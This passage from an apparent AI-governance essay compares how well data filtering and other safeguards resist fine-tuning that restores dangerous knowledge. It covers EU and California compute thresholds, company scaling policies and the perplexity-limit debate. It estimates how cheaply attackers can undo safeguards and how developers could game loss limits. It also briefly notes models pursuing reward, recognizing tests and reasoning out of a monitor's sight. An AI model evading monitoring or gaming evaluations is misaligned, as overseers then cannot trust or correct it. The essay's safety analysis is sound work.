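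The methods also have to be compared on the same test, in the same format. In *Deep Ignorance*, before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering when the models chose from a list of answers, but slightly worse when they rated each answer separately. For agents that work through a task in many steps, the test also has to allow the same amount of computation. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computation changed both the agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

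Scale means both the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method over filtering grew with model size, so a figure measured at one size cannot be applied to another. Dividing by the size of the model or its training set does not remove the problem, because expressing tokens as a share of pretraining reversed the comparison between *Deep Ignorance* and SGTM.

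How methods rank by the fine-tuning needed to undo them can depend on the recovery target. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, suppression took about 9 times as much fine-tuning to undo as token removal when the target was loss on medical articles. But by the time fine-tuning reached about 16 million tokens, equal to 0.08 percent of the pretraining text, the two models were about equally good at medical questions.

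Finally, the fine-tuning budgets have to match, including the text, the batch size and the effort put into finding a good learning rate. The length of the test also matters. If Shilov and colleagues had stopped after 100 steps, SGTM would have looked more resistant than the strict filter, but at 350 steps the two were tied. Publishing the whole curve of loss against fine-tuning tokens lets readers compare methods at any budget within the test, which a single recovery figure does not.

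## Equivalent units in company reports and legal thresholds

Developers rarely publish enough about a safety measure for anyone else to convert its effect into data or compute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that model cards, the reports that accompany a release, often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much compute the filtering used. This makes it hard to explain why filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological threats in some studies but was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or the method works less well on larger models.

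Developers report even less about tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. The available numbers are also in different units. Papers that propose a defense often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while other teams' attacks have overcome such defenses in several hundred steps. If each step uses 16 examples, 300 steps is 4,800 examples, so part of that apparent gap comes from the difference in units.

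### A filter reported in benchmark points

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

The 9.5-point drop doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Converting it to effective compute would show how far the filter set the model back. A rough conversion can assume that the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Going from 33 to 90.5 percent raises the log-odds by 2.96, and falling back to 81 percent loses 0.80 of that, or 27 percent. If the new model had 10 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the filter caused a slowdown of 10^0.27, or 1.9×. If it had 100 times as much, the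 slowdown was 3.5×. We can't tell from the test scores which multiple is right, but in either case the setback is much smaller than the 30× that Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering on medical text.

A proper conversion would need smaller unfiltered models trained with the same recipe. The figure of 90.5 percent implies that Moonshot already had a version trained with the cyberattack material, so one or two more models might be enough. Each would need reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, because a model probably learns much of its skill at long hacking tasks during reinforcement learning. A baseline that is too small would fail nearly every task, so it wouldn't help fit the curve.

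Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, the amount of training on cyberattack material needed to bring its score back to 90.5 percent would matter more than the slowdown.

### Whether 300 million tokens is enough

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. An attacker who already has the text and a working training program can keep fine-tuning at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues likewise note that even when a defense lasts for thousands of steps, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

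The earlier estimates for a run of this length were about $50 and $136, so ten times as much fine-tuning would cost roughly $500 to $1,400. Model size can raise the cost more. If a trillion-parameter model withstood as many tokens as the original run used, fine-tuning it would take about 145 times as much compute and cost roughly $7,000 to $20,000. It would cost less if the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

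Obtaining the text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' test made two passes over about 150 million distinct tokens, equivalent to roughly 1,400 books of 80,000 words each. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a serious bottleneck.

Resistance on this scale would probably stop people from restoring the knowledge by accident or out of curiosity. It would not stop a group with a few thousand dollars, a suitable collection of text and someone who can train models. If a comparable open-weight model without a filter is available, an attacker can also use that one and skip the fine-tuning.

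### Laws that count compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The FLOP total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the obligations of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

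Undoing a safeguard takes far less compute than the Commission's threshold of one-third of the original training compute. The test in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 percent of the original compute, roughly one six-hundredth of the threshold. Relearning biology in the SGTM experiment took 3.6 percent, about a ninth of the threshold, though that model was small and had little pretraining. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which company should do the paperwork for a heavily modified model, but it would almost never apply to someone restoring a dangerous ability.

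California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power to train such a model. An outsider who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore does not appear to qualify as a frontier developer.

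Neither law adjusts the count for safety measures. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the European threshold even if a filter gives it a 7,000× slowdown in virology. This makes sense for a rule about general capability, because the same model might still be excellent at hacking. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the developer could cite a slowdown as evidence. A slowdown in one subject would be weak evidence, though, because the developer would also have to address every other systemic risk.

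The Act also requires developers to document their training compute and how they cleaned and filtered their data. They give this documentation to regulators on request, so the public may never see it. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt.

Raw compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. It also reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, and that Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

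Researchers had argued over this weakness before most of these rules applied. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that compute is the best available first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability. They did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines several measures.

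*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examined what happens when larger pretraining runs stop being the main source of progress. While larger runs drove progress, regulators could follow the leading companies by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities. McCandlish's disclosure supports Hooker's argument against a fixed threshold. It weakens Heim and Koessler's position less, because they treat the threshold as a first filter, which can be lowered when it starts to miss too much.

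### Effective compute in company frameworks

Companies tried to account for algorithmic progress by measuring effective compute instead of raw operations. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute in risk-relevant domains. It also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

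These multiples correspond to small changes in loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by about 7 percent, and a doubling lowers it by about 3 percent. A company therefore needs a precise scaling curve to know whether it has reached a trigger.

Anthropic's reference to risk-relevant domains came close to a safety-adjusted count. Read literally, it would let a filter that caused a 30× slowdown in biology offset more than two successive fourfold increases there, and so postpone two assessments. Using the number this way would be dangerous, because an overestimated slowdown would postpone an evaluation that might reveal that the filter had failed.

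OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer has a multiple. It calls for evaluating every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Anthropic's February 2026 version switched to a time-based schedule, with risk reports every three to six months. A date is easier to check than a multiple that depends on a private curve, but models can change a lot in six months when they are improving quickly.

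### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for limiting how capable models become. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

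On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

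A limit on loss amounts to a limit on effective compute, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a scaling curve. Unlike a limit on raw compute, it also accounts for better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The reply includes Anthropic's loss curve and compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports. The companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared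 only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

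Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies' models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers reliably to those models, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else.

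The relationship also varies over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

Another objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that does not predict the next token. Any of these can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, so the manipulation has almost no commercial cost. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

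*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they probably wouldn't notice every subtler version. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest developer, such as a change of tokenizer, which Mowshowitz also lists as one reason scores from different model families are hard to compare.

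Slowdowns measured by loss have both of these weaknesses. A filtered model and its baseline might respond differently to reinforcement learning, so the gap in loss after pretraining may not match the gap in ability at release. A company reporting a safety measure also has an incentive to game the number, because it benefits from a higher loss on forget text, just as a company under a perplexity limit benefits from a higher loss on general text. Glarou and Jaggi found that a model can have a much higher forget loss and still be almost as easy to retrain.

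Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Errors in the reward can teach a model to pursue high reward instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan cites misbehavior scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. This is the weakest of the three arguments because its evidence comes from only four models from one company. There is also evidence against the objection, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

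Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list four challenges that Pachocki's post already names, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. Another challenge is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, which makes it hard to judge how much capability is left to gain.

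Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, because even a temporary slowdown would give people more time and the rules could be improved later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in pretraining. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or if it broke the limit.

An alternative is to limit how much compute companies spend on making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their activities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. Any rule that gave credit for compute spent on safety would have the same problem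 of definition. Training a filter's classifier is easy to identify as safety work, but training a model to follow instructions is harder to categorize because it makes the model both safer and more useful.

### A threshold in equivalent units

No law sets a threshold in equivalent units, but a regulator could require a 100× slowdown on virology before a company releases a model, or allow the release of open weights only if restoring the ability takes more than a certain amount of fine-tuning.

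A threshold stated as a setback in compute would mean roughly the same thing for different subjects. A tenfold setback is at least the same kind of quantity for hacking and virology, whereas a nine-point drop on a hacking test is not comparable to a nine-point drop on a virology exam. The threshold could also outlast any single benchmark. If models started to score close to 100 percent or the questions leaked, regulators could replace the questions and keep the requirement, provided they checked the new test against the old one.

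The best argument for equivalent units applies only to recovery cost, which a regulator can compare with an attacker's budget. Reporting that a safeguard costs $50 to undo conveys its practical value better than any accuracy score. A slowdown can't be compared with that budget, because it isn't an amount an attacker has to spend.

A slowdown is also a ratio, so a rule based on it favors developers who start with a stronger model. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a filter causes a 100× slowdown on virology, which leaves the model with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute on that subject. Another company trains an unfiltered model of the same design with 10²⁴ FLOP, and this model is less capable in virology. A rule that required a 100× slowdown would approve the more dangerous model and reject the other. A limit on effective compute in the subject would avoid this, but regulators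 would need a common scaling curve for companies with different algorithms and data.

The curve is the main practical obstacle. Only the developer can train the baselines, and training weak ones, for example on text with little virology, changes the result. Publishing the curve would let others check it, but it would also reveal how efficiently the company trains its models. The company could instead show it to outside evaluators who work inside the company, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to, according to 机器之心.

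The baselines take less compute when the slowdown is large. To measure a slowdown of about 100×, a company could train unfiltered baseline models with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the full compute, which together would add 11 percent to the training budget. To measure a slowdown of 2×, it would need at least one baseline with at most half of the full compute and another with more than half.

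Whoever chooses the test can greatly influence the result. A developer could measure loss only on the most specialized terms, or set a recovery target that includes skills an attacker does not need. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A regulator could choose the test instead and keep part of it secret, but it would also have to specify the fine-tuning protocol, because the result depends as much on the protocol as on the model.

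Thresholds also go out of date. If the price of computation halves every two years, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to undo today will cost $12,500 to undo in six years, even if nobody finds a better method. To keep the cost at or above $100,000 for six years, the regulator would have to require $800,000 at release. A threshold in tokens or FLOP doesn't depend on prices, but it gradually loses its connection to the attacker's budget, which it was meant to reflect.

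These problems are more serious for a threshold that certifies a model as safe than for one that rules a model out, because retraining tests can reveal a weak safeguard but can't prove that one is strong. A defensible rule would therefore stop a company from counting a safeguard in its case for release if retraining could undo it with little data or compute. Meeting the threshold would lead only to further testing. Heim and Koessler similarly proposed using training compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

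### What a usable report would state

A company can report these figures even if no law requires it. The table shows what a report on a filter might include. Its entries are invented and describe an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens using 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Text removed | 40 billion tokens (0.7%), replaced with general biology |
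| Compute used for filtering | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to build the filter and 1 × 10²¹ to run it (0.3% of training) |
| Baselines | Four unfiltered models with the same recipe, 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP |
| Slowdown on the forget set | 40× on loss for virology papers, within the measured range |
| Compute penalty on wanted abilities | 4% on general biology, −1% on other subjects |
| Recovery target | 60% on a set of virology questions, answered without a list of choices |
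| Recovery cost | 600 million tokens, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Search for the fastest attack | 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size and text; the fastest one reported |
| Price of that attack | $400 to $1,200 in December 2026, excluding the cost of the text |
| Score with the relevant text in the prompt | 70% on the same questions |

Casper and colleagues found that model cards leave out the amount of text removed and the compute used for filtering, though developers already have both figures. These figures let other researchers judge whether two filters were similar enough to compare, but not whether either filter worked. They are more useful for this comparison if the report also describes how the developer chose what to remove and how often the classifier was wrong.

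The recovery target is a fixed score, rather than the score of an unfiltered model of the same size, because training that second model would double the compute used for pretraining. A fixed score also stays the same between releases. Subject experts should set the score, since 60 percent on a set of questions may be harmless for one topic and alarming for another.

If no attack reaches the target, the report should describe the result as "not recovered after 600 million tokens" instead of giving a bare figure. It should also include the full curves for the fastest attacks.

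Some details could help an attacker, such as which fine-tuning text worked best. A developer could share those details only with outside evaluators and publish the size of the text, its general type and the number of attempts. The evaluators could then repeat the fastest attack, try some of their own, and publish any recovery that needed less data or compute than the developer's.
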